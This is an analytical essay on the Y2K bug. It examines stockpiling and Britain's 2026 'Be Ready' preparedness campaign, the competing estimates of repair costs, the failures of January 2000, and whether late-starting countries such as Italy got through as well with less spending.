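These percentages are almost certainly higher than the share of people who acted. In August 1999, only about 14 percent mentioned getting extra cash when Gallup asked an open question about precautions, but 25 percent agreed that they would withdraw a large amount when the interviewer named that precaution. The difference was larger for getting the bank to confirm one's balance, which 8 percent mentioned unprompted and 51 percent agreed to. Gallup (1999) thought the unprompted answers would probably be the better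 predictor as the date approached.

Polls taken afterwards support this. In CBS News' *Poll: Americans OK With Y2K*, about a quarter of Americans said they had stocked up on food or water, and 61 percent said they had done nothing to prepare. Many years later, when YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over, just 7 percent remembered their family stockpiling supplies and 9 percent remembered withdrawing cash. People probably forget buying a few extra tins, so the CBS News figure is the better one to use.

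In the earlier example, if a quarter of households had each bought three extra days of food in the same week, food sales would have risen by 11 percent, and the shops could have met that demand from their two days of stock. So even a late rush by the people who did prepare might have been manageable. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported some stockpiling but no real panic. The worst case it mentioned in its summary was at least one bank that ran out of cash and closed for a day.

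Companies also built up stocks, especially those that depended on foreign suppliers and could not check whether the suppliers had finished their repairs. Brown and Campbell reported that economists expected inventories to rise in late 1999 and fall in early 2000, but warned that the effect would be very hard to measure, even afterwards. Buying early changes the timing of sales more than the total. If a factory normally orders 100 parts a week and orders 150 a week for the four weeks before the new year, it can order 50 a week for the next four. The factory pays for storage and ties up some money, while its supplier has a busy month followed by a quiet one.

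### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Britain has published advice on household supplies since May 2024. At the time, the British Retail Consortium, which represents supermarkets, warned people not to bulk-buy and pointed out that most households already had enough food in the cupboard. On 22 October 2026 the government relaunched the advice as "Be Ready", a three-year campaign to prepare households for three days of disruption. France, Ireland and the Netherlands use the same three-day period, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026).

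The campaign's checklist, *Be ready for emergencies*, includes three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no refrigeration or cooking, a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a charged power bank, medicines, and cash in notes and coins. The campaign advises households to start with what they already own and buy missing items on ordinary shopping trips. The stated reason for buying gradually is to spread the cost, but doing so also protects shops from a rush.

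The Cabinet Office's announcement of the campaign focused on severe weather, citing the previous winter's storms and the summer's wildfires, and did not mention AI. The campaign's home page, *Are you emergency ready?*, adds cyberattacks. Ministers had separately warned that AI could increase the risk of cyberattacks (Cedar News, *UK Urges Households to Keep 3 Days of Food and Water*, 2026), but AI is not the main reason for the campaign, whose advice covers a much broader range of emergencies.

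Before the launch, hostile states had been more prominent in press reports, which relied on officials who had spoken to the Financial Times. AGCC's *Britons told to stockpile food and water for emergencies* mentioned Russian threats and an Iran-linked cyberattack on a small British energy facility. Cyberattacks can also interrupt the food supply directly. In May 2025, an attack on a major supplier left it unable to restock supermarkets including Aldi and Tesco, according to Which?'s *Maybe prepping isn't as extreme as it sounds*.

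Sweden has gone further than Britain on cash, advising people to keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly $105) in case the national payment systems fail. In 2026 it also announced that the state would start building reserves of food, fuel and power for a crisis or conflict, according to Semafor's *UK government urges public to stockpile food* (2026). In 2025 the Dutch central bank recommended keeping €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days, citing geopolitical tension and cyber threats. The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy, also from 2025, aimed for households to be able to manage for at least 72 hours. It covered threats ranging from war and sabotage to cyberattacks and natural disasters.

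A household can store the same food for a storm as for a cyberattack, but the cause affects how long the food has to last. Three days' worth is reasonable if repair crews and supplies can come from places that still have power. After a technology-wide failure, other places may need the same crews, so three days' worth could be too little.

### How many people follow the advice

Between February and May 2026, before the campaign began, the British government surveyed 10,791 adults about what they had at home. Sixty percent reported having about three days of food that keeps and needs no cooking, down from 66 percent a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026). On a separate question that left out the cooking condition, 85 percent reported having at least three days of food. Many people evidently rely on foods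 such as pasta and rice, which are of little use in a power cut without a camping stove.

Water was the biggest gap. In the survey, 37 percent of people ticked a box to say they had three days of bottled water. But when they were asked how many litres they had, only 4 percent had enough for everyone in the household, and 82 percent did not have enough for one day. As in 1999, a simple checklist made people look much better prepared than they were.

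Sixty percent had some cash at home, but as little as £10 per person counted. That would not buy much food for three days, and the British checklist doesn't recommend an amount. Only 23 percent owned a radio that would work in a power cut, although the government would need some way to reach people whose phones had run out of battery.

Only 23 percent of adults remembered seeing any advice in the past year. Of those who could recall where they saw it, 56 percent had acted on it, which is roughly one in eight of all adults.

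Such a slow response does not strain the shops' supplies, but it leaves most of the buying still to be done. A family of four needs 36 litres of water for three days. If the government had to warn of an imminent failure, almost every household would be short of water, and many would go looking for it at once. This is a good reason to run the campaign while nothing is happening, even if people are then more likely to ignore it.

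### Alarm, cost and responsibility

Some people object that such campaigns frighten the public. One government official promised "common sense, not scaremongering", AGCC reported. Another said the campaign would be nothing like "duck and cover", the American campaign of the 1950s and 1960s about nuclear attack (Midlane, 2026, *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food*). In the Cabinet Office's survey, 19 percent said they avoided thinking about emergencies because they found it stressful, but 84 percent thought it important for the government to tell households how to prepare. Most people apparently want the information, and how officials present it probably matters more than whether they publish it.

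Cost is a more serious problem. Twenty-nine percent of those surveyed said that a lack of money stopped them from preparing further, and 18 percent cited a lack of space. The government replied that many steps are free, such as joining the register that gas, water and electricity companies use to identify customers who need extra help. It had also designed the campaign with charities that work with people who use food banks or have insecure housing. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, argued that people who can prepare should, because this lets the emergency services concentrate on those who cannot.

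His argument also applies to shops. Suppose an emergency halves food deliveries for three days and the shops have no other stock. If no household has a reserve, the shops can meet only half the demand. If half of the households eat from their reserves, the shops can feed the other half in full. But if the households with reserves go shopping too, just to be safe, the poorer households without reserves are no better off than if nobody had any.

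The last objection is that governments are handing their own job to individuals. Some politicians openly want people to do more. A supporter of a Conservative plan to send every home an emergency pamphlet wanted people to think more about themselves and their families, and saw preparation as part of being a citizen, according to PoliticsHome's *Tories draw up plans for household emergency planning pamphlet*. But in the Cabinet Office's survey, 82 percent wanted the UK government to take all or much of the responsibility for preparing their area for an emergency, and only 31 percent thought they should take that much themselves.

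Jarvis's reply about the emergency services answers only part of this objection. A family can store water, but it cannot repair the water company's pumps or make them harder to attack. It is reasonable for households to keep supplies in addition to that work, but not instead of it. Sweden, at least, is building state reserves as well as advising households to keep their own.

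## What failed in 2000, and what had preparation cost?

The Federal Reserve spent about $100 million printing extra banknotes. Repairing and replacing computer systems cost the United States roughly $100 billion, but nobody kept full accounts of the work, and the published totals cover different things.

### What the totals include

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected several competing estimates in its final report. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* includes the figures Koskinen gave on New Year's Day. The Australian figure comes from *The Y2K scare* (2005) by Quiggin, an economist who thinks most of the money was wasted.

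| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget office | $8.34 billion | US federal government |
| Federal Reserve staff | $65 billion | United States, 1998–2000 |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | $114 billion | United States, 1995–2001, computer systems only |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | United States |
| Koskinen | $200 billion | World, half of it in the United States |
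| IDC, in a separate project | $320 billion | World, including $134 billion in the United States |
| A Newsweek journalist | $500 billion | World |
| Australian government | A$12 billion | Australia |

The Senate report also gives $100 billion for the United States, a figure that comes partly from IDC's estimate of $114 billion. The Commerce Department had paid IDC, a market research firm, for that estimate, which the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* quoted. Brown and Campbell, who wrote the department's report, compared IDC's figure with the lower Federal Reserve estimate and settled on "the neighborhood of $100 billion". The Senate committee repeated their figure. Brown and Campbell were confident that the total was at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to be more than $150 billion.

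IDC based its estimate on surveys of 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses. The estimate includes spending on staff, contractors, hardware and software. It leaves out legal fees and the cost of dealing with chips in equipment other than computers, so it excludes much of the spending on factory machinery.

The Federal Reserve's staff started instead from what companies had told the SEC, and added government spending. Their $65 billion looks much lower than $114 billion, but it covers only three years. IDC's figures for the same three years are:

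31.9 + 28.9 + 5.2 = $66.0 billion

Most of the gap is therefore money that organisations spent before 1998. The close match may be partly luck, because the two estimates don't cover exactly the same costs and the Federal Reserve's staff thought their own figure might be too low.

The worldwide totals are less reliable. Koskinen put spending outside the United States at $100 billion, while IDC's larger estimate implies $186 billion. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that it is not well supported by evidence.

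Some estimates multiplied the number of lines of code by a price per line, often a dollar. In 1996 the going rate for repairing large business programs was $1 to $2 a line, according to Thomas, and people expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, the price fell to a few cents because automatic tools became much better, so an early estimate that nobody updated could be far too high. For example, the railway company Union Pacific had 12 million lines to check, which would come to $12 million at a dollar a line but $360,000 at three cents.

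Replacements are even harder to count. Suppose a company plans to replace its accounting system in 2002 for $10 million, but does it in 1999 because the old system has the date fault. A survey may record the whole $10 million as Y2K spending. If the company borrows the money at 6 percent, the interest for those three years is:

10 × 1.06³ − 10 = $1.9 million

The real cost is a little higher, because the new system will also wear out sooner. But if the company would have bought the system in 1999 anyway, the bug cost it nothing, even if its accounts list the purchase as a Y2K project. Brown and Campbell warned that Y2K work was often hard to separate from normal maintenance and upgrades. The Senate Special Committee wrote that a large percentage of the spending came out of existing computer budgets, but did not say how large.

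The totals also left out the cost of delaying new systems, which a survey of repair budgets would not count. Late in 1999 many companies stopped installing new systems to avoid disturbing the ones they had tested, and IBM reported slower sales of its more complex machines.

Australia's figure of A$12 billion may also be too high. The federal government spent A$544 million on its programme, including A$530 million on its own systems. Quiggin thought this was a suspiciously small share of the national total for a government of that size, especially because it had prepared more systematically than other organisations.

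### Faults found before 2000

The tests found real faults. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at its Sterling Heights plant, the security system failed, and so did the time clocks that recorded employees' hours, so the company could not have paid its staff. In a similar test by a Swedish nuclear utility in mid-1998, the reactor's computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault in the field equipment for its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles that would have stopped the missiles from firing.

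Thomas reports all three cases, some with better support than others. The Chrysler story includes a quotation from the company's chairman, and The Times reported the Rapier story, but for the Swedish reactor Thomas cites only a web page. If the reactor story is true, the utility would have lost a lot of electricity. The fault would not necessarily have endangered anyone, since a shutdown is usually the safe response when a reactor's computers fail.

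The food company Kraft published more useful numbers, because it also counted the equipment that worked. It tested 832 factory controllers and found that 10 percent, or 83, used dates in some way. Of those 83, 4 percent had a fault:

0.04 × 83 = about 3 controllers

Three of the 832 controllers Kraft tested were faulty, or roughly 0.4 percent. Kraft treated all 832 as critical because a failure would force it to stop the controller's production line and destroy any food that might be undercooked. It had no way of knowing in advance which three were faulty. Brown and Campbell explained that most of the cost of Y2K work was in searching and testing, while repairs were relatively cheap.

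### The forecast for embedded chips

In late 1998 and early 1999, experts were still projecting that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips would fail. The Senate Special Committee reported a failure rate of 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, from tests in the last three months of 1999. The earlier forecast was 2,000 to 3,000 times higher. At the new rate, a year's shipments would contain about 50,000 faulty chips, rather than the 100 million Koskinen had mentioned in 1998.

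The committee did not explain such a large difference. Some of it may come from counting different things. The high British estimates included faults that would not have caused a breakdown. Kraft's 0.4 percent was for factory controllers, which probably use dates more often than the average chip.

The way chips use time also made serious failures less likely. A pump controller may subtract a starting time from a finishing time to work out how fast water is flowing. It gets the wrong answer if the year changes between the two readings, but the next answer will be right because both readings will be in 2000. Brown and Campbell pointed out that switching such equipment off and on again might correct it. Quiggin added that a device that needed the right date to work would also fail whenever it briefly lost power, such as during a battery change.

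The better estimate came too late to save much money. IDC had expected more than 85 percent of the companies it surveyed to finish their Y2K projects by the end of September 1999.

### The most serious failures

The failure with the gravest known consequences was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. Its laboratory used a program that staff had written 12 years earlier to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The program combined blood test results with other information, including the woman's age. From the beginning of January 2000 it calculated ages wrongly, and the laboratory reported some high-risk pregnancies as low-risk. Those women therefore did not get the usual offer of amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the baby that can give a definite diagnosis.

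The laboratory did not find the error until late May. Chozos's *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, which used the official inquiry report, gives a total of 158 women with wrong results. Two of them had late abortions, and two had babies with Down's syndrome. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news story about the same inquiry, gives about 150 women out of 4,000 tested and four such births. An earlier Independent story, *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, quotes the hospital's acting chief executive blaming the age calculation. The sources agree on the cause and roughly on the number of women, but not on the number of births.

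Staff outside the laboratory noticed how few high-risk results were coming back, but the hospital assumed that it was seeing a different mix of women. The inquiry concluded that the service's earlier success had made people overconfident. Chozos and The Independent both say that an audit revealed the error. Thomas credits a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, but this is unlikely. Women usually had the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, so even those tested in early January would not normally have given birth until June, after the laboratory had found the error.

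The most serious American failure involved spy satellites. At midnight GMT on New Year's Eve, computers at a ground station stopped processing the satellites' data. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported that the outage lasted two to three hours. Staff then switched to a manual system at about half the normal capacity and raised it to about 90 percent over the next two days, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). Some data were permanently lost.

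The Y2K repair had caused the failure. Engineers had tested the repair in sections, because a full test would have meant stopping a system that the Pentagon wanted to keep running. Each section worked, but two were incompatible. The end-to-end test that the GAO recommended would probably have found the incompatibility.

It is less clear how much the failure mattered. Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch* says the Pentagon denied a Chicago Tribune report that photographic satellites were all but blinded for nearly three days. In CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky*, John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, calls the failure a significant event with "insignificant consequences". The Pentagon's spokesman said other systems had covered the gap and missile warning had never been at risk, but he would not name the system that had failed. When a reporter asked how the Pentagon could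 know that data it had never seen were unimportant, he repeated that it had other ways to get the information.

Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but some of those reactors probably had faults and did not shut down. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported only minor problems at five American nuclear plants. The Senate Special Committee later counted seven, all in systems that did not affect safety, and it listed the faults at two Spanish plants as non-critical. Its most serious nuclear case was in Ukraine, where a system failure cut a plant's output by 45 percent.

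### Lost money and minor faults

Card terminals in Britain failed in the last days of December 1999 because they checked dates four working days ahead and could not handle a date in 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales, according to a news report that Thomas quotes. The Senate's list also includes this failure. In the United States, some shops charged customers' cards more than once because they had not installed a free software update. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the government health insurance scheme, arrived a day late. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until 19 January.

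Most of the other failures were just annoying. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years. The security system at a federal building in Omaha left the doors open, but the building was empty for renovation.

As with the satellites, some of the damage came from preparation. New software filled the government pages of Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors, and the telephone company had to reprint those pages. The emergency call system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during a Y2K test. The costliest case was probably an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills after a badly managed replacement of its systems. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Thomas was an expert witness in the court case that followed.

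### Failures that nobody reported

Britain was one of the 32 countries that recorded no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website. Yet the Senate Special Committee, working largely from news reports, listed problems in Britain that included birth certificates dated 1900, failed tills at a Sainsbury's supermarket, and surveys in which about 5 percent of private firms had computer failures. Canada also recorded no incidents, although prison doors failed in British Columbia. In France, which was not among the countries the committee named, more than 15 percent of small businesses had trouble with their finance, personnel or production systems.

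Companies and governments gained nothing by reporting faults they had already corrected. Even before the new year, more than 70 percent of companies in surveys cited by the President's Council said they had already had Y2K failures, but the public had heard of almost none of them. Quiggin quotes the Council's passage on these surveys as a sign of how easily companies could repair faults after they appeared.

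Officials sometimes did not hear promptly about failures in their own organisations. About two and a half hours after the satellite ground station failed, the admiral in charge of the Pentagon's Y2K monitoring told reporters there had been no glitches. The Department of Defense later said nobody had told him about the failure. The Sheffield error was found too late for any count made in January to include it.

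The lists also contain failures that may have had nothing to do with dates, such as a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, on the Senate's list. The Senate committee said it could not verify each incident or attribute it specifically to Y2K.

Under-reporting could easily have hidden thousands of small faults that each lost a company a few hours' work, though probably not a disaster, since a long power cut or a bank failure is hard to conceal. It is therefore impossible to add up the cost of the failures and compare it with the cost of the repairs.

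### Benefits apart from the repairs

Supporters of the spending often point out that it did more than correct dates. The best-supported benefit is that organisations found out what computers they had. Before Y2K, the Defense Department did not know how many of its systems were mission-critical, according to the Senate Special Committee. Some organisations also wrote documentation for their old programs for the first time. Nobody seems to have worked out what these changes were worth.

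Companies and agencies also replaced a lot of old equipment. In November 1999 Commerce Secretary Bill Daley predicted that this would raise productivity, saying "I think the dividend will be real", but his own department's economists were more cautious. Brown and Campbell thought Y2K work had diverted money from investments that would have raised productivity more, although buying some new systems early made up for part of the loss. The Senate committee noted that productivity had kept rising during the repairs, but it might have risen anyway.

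It is also easy to count new computers inconsistently. Including the benefits of systems that a company would have bought anyway, but not their price, makes the programme look better than it was.

Emergency planners gained new contacts and revised many local disaster plans. Federal and state officials were considering whether to keep using the system that had collected reports on the night of the date change. The Senate Special Committee thought the new contacts would be valuable in later emergencies, but in February 2000 it did not yet have evidence of this.

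Nobody did a full evaluation afterwards, which might have settled such questions. Quiggin found that Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort was a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. An evaluation would also have had to consider new risks that the work created. To get repairs done in time, many organisations had given outside contractors access to sensitive systems. The GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for letting foreign nationals work on software critical to air safety, and in February 2000 nobody knew whether this had led to a security breach.

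## Did countries that spent little fare as well?

Without a proper evaluation, the best available test is to compare the countries and organisations that prepared thoroughly with those that did not. Several countries that started late entered 2000 about as smoothly as Britain and the United States. This surprised even people who had worked on the problem. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter on an international Y2K group, had expected "some significant blowouts". She said the question of why things had gone so well was "plaguing all of us", according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a January 2000 news article.

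If countries that barely prepared suffered almost no harm, much of the money spent elsewhere was probably wasted. This comparison is the strongest evidence for over-preparation, but it depends on how little those countries really did and whether repairs made by others protected them.

### Quiggin's case for fix on failure

Quiggin made the argument in 2005. He had already published sceptical articles in September and December 1999, so he was not relying only on hindsight.

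Quiggin's main example was Italy, which most observers considered the least prepared of the rich countries. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. With months to go, the body's head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Organisations repaired only their critical systems, and most advocates of Y2K work thought even those repairs inadequate. On 8 November, Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but nothing serious happened there. Quiggin added that Eastern Europe and the poorer countries had almost entirely ignored the bug, and that unprepared small firms and schools had few problems, if any, when they reopened in January.

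He also had evidence from 1999 itself. Many organisations start their accounting year before January, so their fiscal year 2000 began in 1999, and their financial software had to handle it months early. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of all Y2K failures would occur during 1999. If the rest came in 2000, there would be nearly two failures that year for every one in 1999:

65 ÷ 35 = 1.9

Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate was that none would fail in 2000 either, even if nobody made any more repairs.

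A count of zero is good evidence against hundreds of failures but weaker evidence against a handful. If the true expected number of critical failures in 1999 was two, and failures were independent, the chance of seeing none would still be about 14 percent, and one would expect about four in 2000. The fiscal year also tested mainly financial software. Embedded systems such as pump controllers do not depend on the accounting year, and Gartner's forecast included a separate spike for them. Many organisations had already repaired their financial software by then, although Quiggin pointed out that some organisations that came through safely were poorly prepared.

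He concluded that fixing systems only after they failed would have been right for the vast majority of them, even in large companies and government agencies. The exceptions were a few critical systems that had to respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system. A payroll program, by contrast, runs at intervals, so staff may have time to correct it and run it again before payday.

Quiggin thought the evidence available early in 1999 should have been enough to justify this policy, and that it was clearly decisive by the middle of the year. By then American organisations had spent most of the money. IDC estimated for the Commerce Department that they spent $28.9 billion in 1999 and $5.2 billion in 2000. If they spent evenly through 1999, about $20 billion of the $114 billion total was still unspent in July, so a change of policy then could have saved less than a fifth of the total.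 To show that the earlier spending was avoidable, Quiggin would need evidence that was available in 1997 or 1998.

### How little did Italy spend?

Some critics claimed that the Italian government had spent only £1.6 million on the bug. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* called this misleading, because Gartner had said the sum was just the running cost of Italy's coordinating body. IDC estimated that Italian organisations, public and private, spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, roughly a thousand times as much.

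The International Y2K Cooperation Center used IDC's figures for 50 countries to calculate what it called the Y2K Spending Index. It wanted to divide each country's spending by the number of digital systems there. Nobody had reliable counts of those, so it used telephone lines instead:

index = Y2K spending in 1999 ÷ number of telephone lines

Thomas reproduces the Center's calculation for three countries. The published results differ slightly from what these rounded numbers give:

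| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines (1997) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

The United States spent almost 14 times as much as Italy in total but only twice as much per line of code. By that second measure, Italy spent less than the leaders but did not ignore the bug.

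Across the 50 countries, the index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The Center argued that the real range of spending was much smaller than it appeared, which is fair for Italy but less convincing for Bulgaria. Sweden's figure is 159 times Bulgaria's. Lower wages made the same repair cheaper in Bulgaria, which must explain part of that gap but can hardly explain all of it.

The index also understates the spending gap between countries that started early and those that started late, because it leaves out everything spent before 1999. IDC estimated that the United States spent $114 billion from 1995 to 2001, or about $663 per line. If Italy spent nothing outside 1999, its figure stays at $97, and the American one is nearly seven times as high instead of twice. The real ratio was probably between the two. The American figure is uncertain even for 1999, since IDC's other estimate,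 $28.9 billion, would give an index of $168.

The number of telephone lines is a poor measure of the number of computers. A household in Naples with a telephone and no computer adds to Italy's count, while a bank's computer centre might have few telephones but millions of lines of faulty code. Suppose the United States had one computer for every telephone line and Italy had one for every two. Then Italy's $97 per line would be $194 per computer, almost the same as the American figure. If the two countries instead had the same number of computers per line, Italy spent about half as much per computer. The index would be the same in both cases, and it doesn't account for how old or complicated the computers were.

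The Center also used the number of telephones per 1,000 people, which ranged from 19 in India to 679 in Sweden, as a rough measure of how much a country depended on digital systems. Countries with more telephones per person generally had a higher index, which the Center took to mean that more dependent countries had spent proportionately more. But countries with many telephones also tend to be rich and pay their programmers well, so their index would probably be somewhat higher anyway.

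Despite its faults, the index casts doubt on Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries responded systematically on a large scale, because Sweden had the highest figure. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also reported that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. We therefore can't judge the effects of neglect from the quiet New Year in these countries.

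### Repairs that the Italian government didn't know about

*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) recounts what Stuart Umpleby, who studied social systems at George Washington University, heard about Italy at a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000. Italy's national coordinator, appointed in late 1998, had no office, staff or budget for several months. When he began checking with the key utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Observers at first worried that Italy had learned of the bug too late, and then didn't believe that it could have finished so quickly.

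The explanation seemed to be that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and major businesses for some time, and nobody had told the government. The companies' factories and offices in Italy needed electricity and telephones. Shell, for example, ran training seminars abroad and shared information about vulnerable systems. Motorola budgeted $225 million for Y2K, including help for its Asian suppliers, and paid overtime to staff who supported paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year.

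Y2K managers probably didn't invent this explanation after their forecasts failed, because American embassies had already heard it in the autumn of 1999. The embassies were gathering information on whether to evacuate citizens or send emergency supplies abroad, and the multinationals they consulted didn't seem very worried and said that the local utilities were in good shape. In November, the month of Taskforce 2000's travel warning, the United States decided against any large evacuation.

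This also distorts the comparison of spending, because the American total included substantial sums that multinationals spent on preparations abroad. If an American company paid for repairs in Milan, the money may have counted toward the American total even though Italy benefited.

Multinationals had little reason to repair the computers in a school or a town hall. Thomas lists Italian courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by 100 years. Help from foreign companies can explain why Italy kept its electricity, but not why its smaller public bodies avoided serious trouble.

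Eastern Europe also did more than Quiggin suggested, at least where the danger was greatest. Umpleby writes that in the spring of 1999, reactor monitoring systems in Russia and Ukraine were found to have the date fault. Without repairs, operators would have had to shut the reactors down. A reactor needs electricity for cooling long after it stops, and the remaining power stations could not have fully supplied both the reactors and the population. American and European organisations helped local engineers repair the essential equipment. Some coal, oil and gas power stations there had faults in their automatic controls, so staff ran them by hand.

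### What did late starters save?

The *late-start advantage* is the money saved by waiting while others pay to develop tools and learn where the faults are. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but those who waited could do it for a few cents.

The saving on a whole project was probably smaller than these prices suggest. The Senate Special Committee says organisations used the common estimate of a dollar a line for assessing, repairing and testing their programs, but the later price of a few cents may not have covered all three. Automatic tools could find and correct dates quickly, but somebody still had to test the result. If testing was half the cost of a project and did not get cheaper, the total could not fall by more than half.

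Countries that started late also knew which systems to check. Koskinen's favourite example, in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), was lifts. Engineers at first assumed that lifts were at risk, and about a year of testing showed that they were not. A country that started after that could largely ignore its lifts. In mid-1999 the American chemical manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the systems in chemical plants that were at risk and how to repair them. Umpleby notes that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads on power grids, water networks and pipelines. Once a manufacturer had found the fault in its product, customers in every country could use that finding.

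Suppose ten companies use the same 100 models of controller, and testing a model costs $1,000. The first company tests them all for $100,000, finds that two are faulty and publishes the result. Each of the other nine then tests only those two models, for $2,000. They spend 2 percent as much as the first company and fare just as well. But the first company's money was not wasted, because without its tests nobody would have known which two models to check.

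Quiggin had two answers to this. First, he found the claim that late starters borrowed others' work hard to reconcile with the official view that organisations had to check vast numbers of individual devices. This is a good objection to the official advice on embedded systems. NERC had warned that two devices with the same model number might contain different chips, in which case a test at one power station would not reliably predict the result at another. Since late starters managed with other people's test results, either such differences rarely mattered or the late starters were lucky. The objection is weaker for business software, where the borrowed tools worked on any program in the right language.

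His other answer was to ask why Australia had not borrowed too, as Italy had. With hindsight, perhaps it should have. Australia was a small part of the world market, so the tools would probably have appeared without it. But this was hard to see at the time, because people expected the price of repairs to rise and so thought waiting would be more expensive.

It would also have been impossible for everybody to wait. The American government began coordinated work in 1995, and according to Koskinen some agencies were still repairing systems as fast as they could in mid-1999. He thought the major banks would never have finished if they had all started that year. This is the judgement of the man who ran the American programme, and better tools would have shortened the work for late starters, but those tools existed because earlier customers had paid for them.

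Quiggin, in *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, described the idea that repairs elsewhere protected the unprepared as "some form of herd immunity". The comparison fits purchased software better than programs written in-house. A company in Milan that used an American accounting package could install the supplier's corrected version, often for free. If its own staff had written the program, the fault remained until someone repaired that program, regardless of repairs made elsewhere.

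### Last-minute repairs and clocks turned back

The Senate Special Committee thought forecasters had underestimated how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999. It gave no figures, and probably nobody had any, because information about other countries was often weeks or months out of date. If the committee was right, the late countries repaired systems before they broke, rather than relying on fix on failure, but took less time and spent less money than the early starters. That would be evidence against the early starters' slow and expensive programmes, but not evidence for doing nothing.

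Koskinen accepted that many organisations had made quick repairs at the end and "gotten through it well", but he thought this worked only for those with simple systems. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, made a similar point in *Y2K aftermath - Companies that got away without doing Y2K work were plain lucky* (2000). Guenier wrote that a small firm with a faulty invoicing program could write its invoices by hand while somebody repaired it, but a telephone company with millions of customers could not.

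According to the Senate Special Committee, most organisations outside the United States that made repairs set their clocks back. This was sensible for many machines, because a controller that only needs to know how much time has passed works as well with its clock set to 1972 as to 2000. The success of this method supports Quiggin's view that few such devices depended on the right date. But a country could also report no failures while leaving the real repair for later, and nobody seems to have added up what those later repairs cost.

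Some of the late countries' success came from good contingency plans. Many had started so late that planning for failure was their only option, and their plans worked better than the committee had expected. Utilities put extra staff on duty and switched equipment to manual operation. The timing also helped. Umpleby reports that some power equipment failed on New Year's Eve, but with so many factories and offices shut down, electricity use was by one account a third of normal. Other power stations easily made up the loss. The same failures on a cold working day might have caused power cuts.

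### Did less computerised countries have less to lose?

Many power and telephone companies in developing countries used analogue equipment, with gauges instead of digital readouts. An analogue gauge doesn't store the year, so it can't have a date error. American forecasters had often assumed that the rest of the world worked as the United States did. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, admitted that the Pentagon might have made the same assumption.

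The Independent reported that Rome's officials said the city's backwardness would help them avoid chaos on New Year's Eve. Their claim had some truth for Italy as a whole. OECD's *ICT expenditures as a percentage of GDP, 1997* (1999) lists 27 countries, apparently from the highest spending on computers, software and telecommunications to the lowest. The United States is fourth and Italy is 22nd.

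Quiggin accepted this explanation for very poor countries with few computers but called it "absurd" for a country like Italy, where computers were widespread, though less so than in America. He added that less advanced countries should have had the worst problems, because they relied more on old mainframes and on programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

He is right about Italy. A country ranked 22nd among mostly rich countries still has a great many computers, so their number cannot explain why it avoided serious trouble. His second point holds for some kinds of backwardness but not others. An Italian bank with a 20-year-old mainframe was probably more at risk than one with a new system. A power station in a poor country that had never replaced its analogue controls was less at risk than either. We cannot say whether older technology made a country safer or more vulnerable without knowing how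 many systems of each kind it had.

### Small firms and schools

Small organisations are a better test than Italy in one respect, because they were in the same countries as the large organisations that prepared. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee reported that half of small and medium-sized American businesses and over 90 percent of doctors' offices had yet to address the problem. Few failures were reported among the more than 23 million small businesses in the United States. The President's Council suggested that firms do not report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin replied that, if so, most small businesses had succeeded by fixing problems only after they occurred.

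Quiggin may have overestimated how many firms did nothing. The UK Government wrote that small British firms had largely heeded its campaign, although it had an obvious interest in believing so. A firm could also spend very little because it had checked and found nothing wrong. In a comment on *The misallocation of scepticism* (John Q, 2006), a blog post in which Quiggin repeated his argument, an IT manager described his small company's whole Y2K effort. He bought a couple of books, spent about a day checking the critical systems, found no obvious date problems and ordered extra stock.

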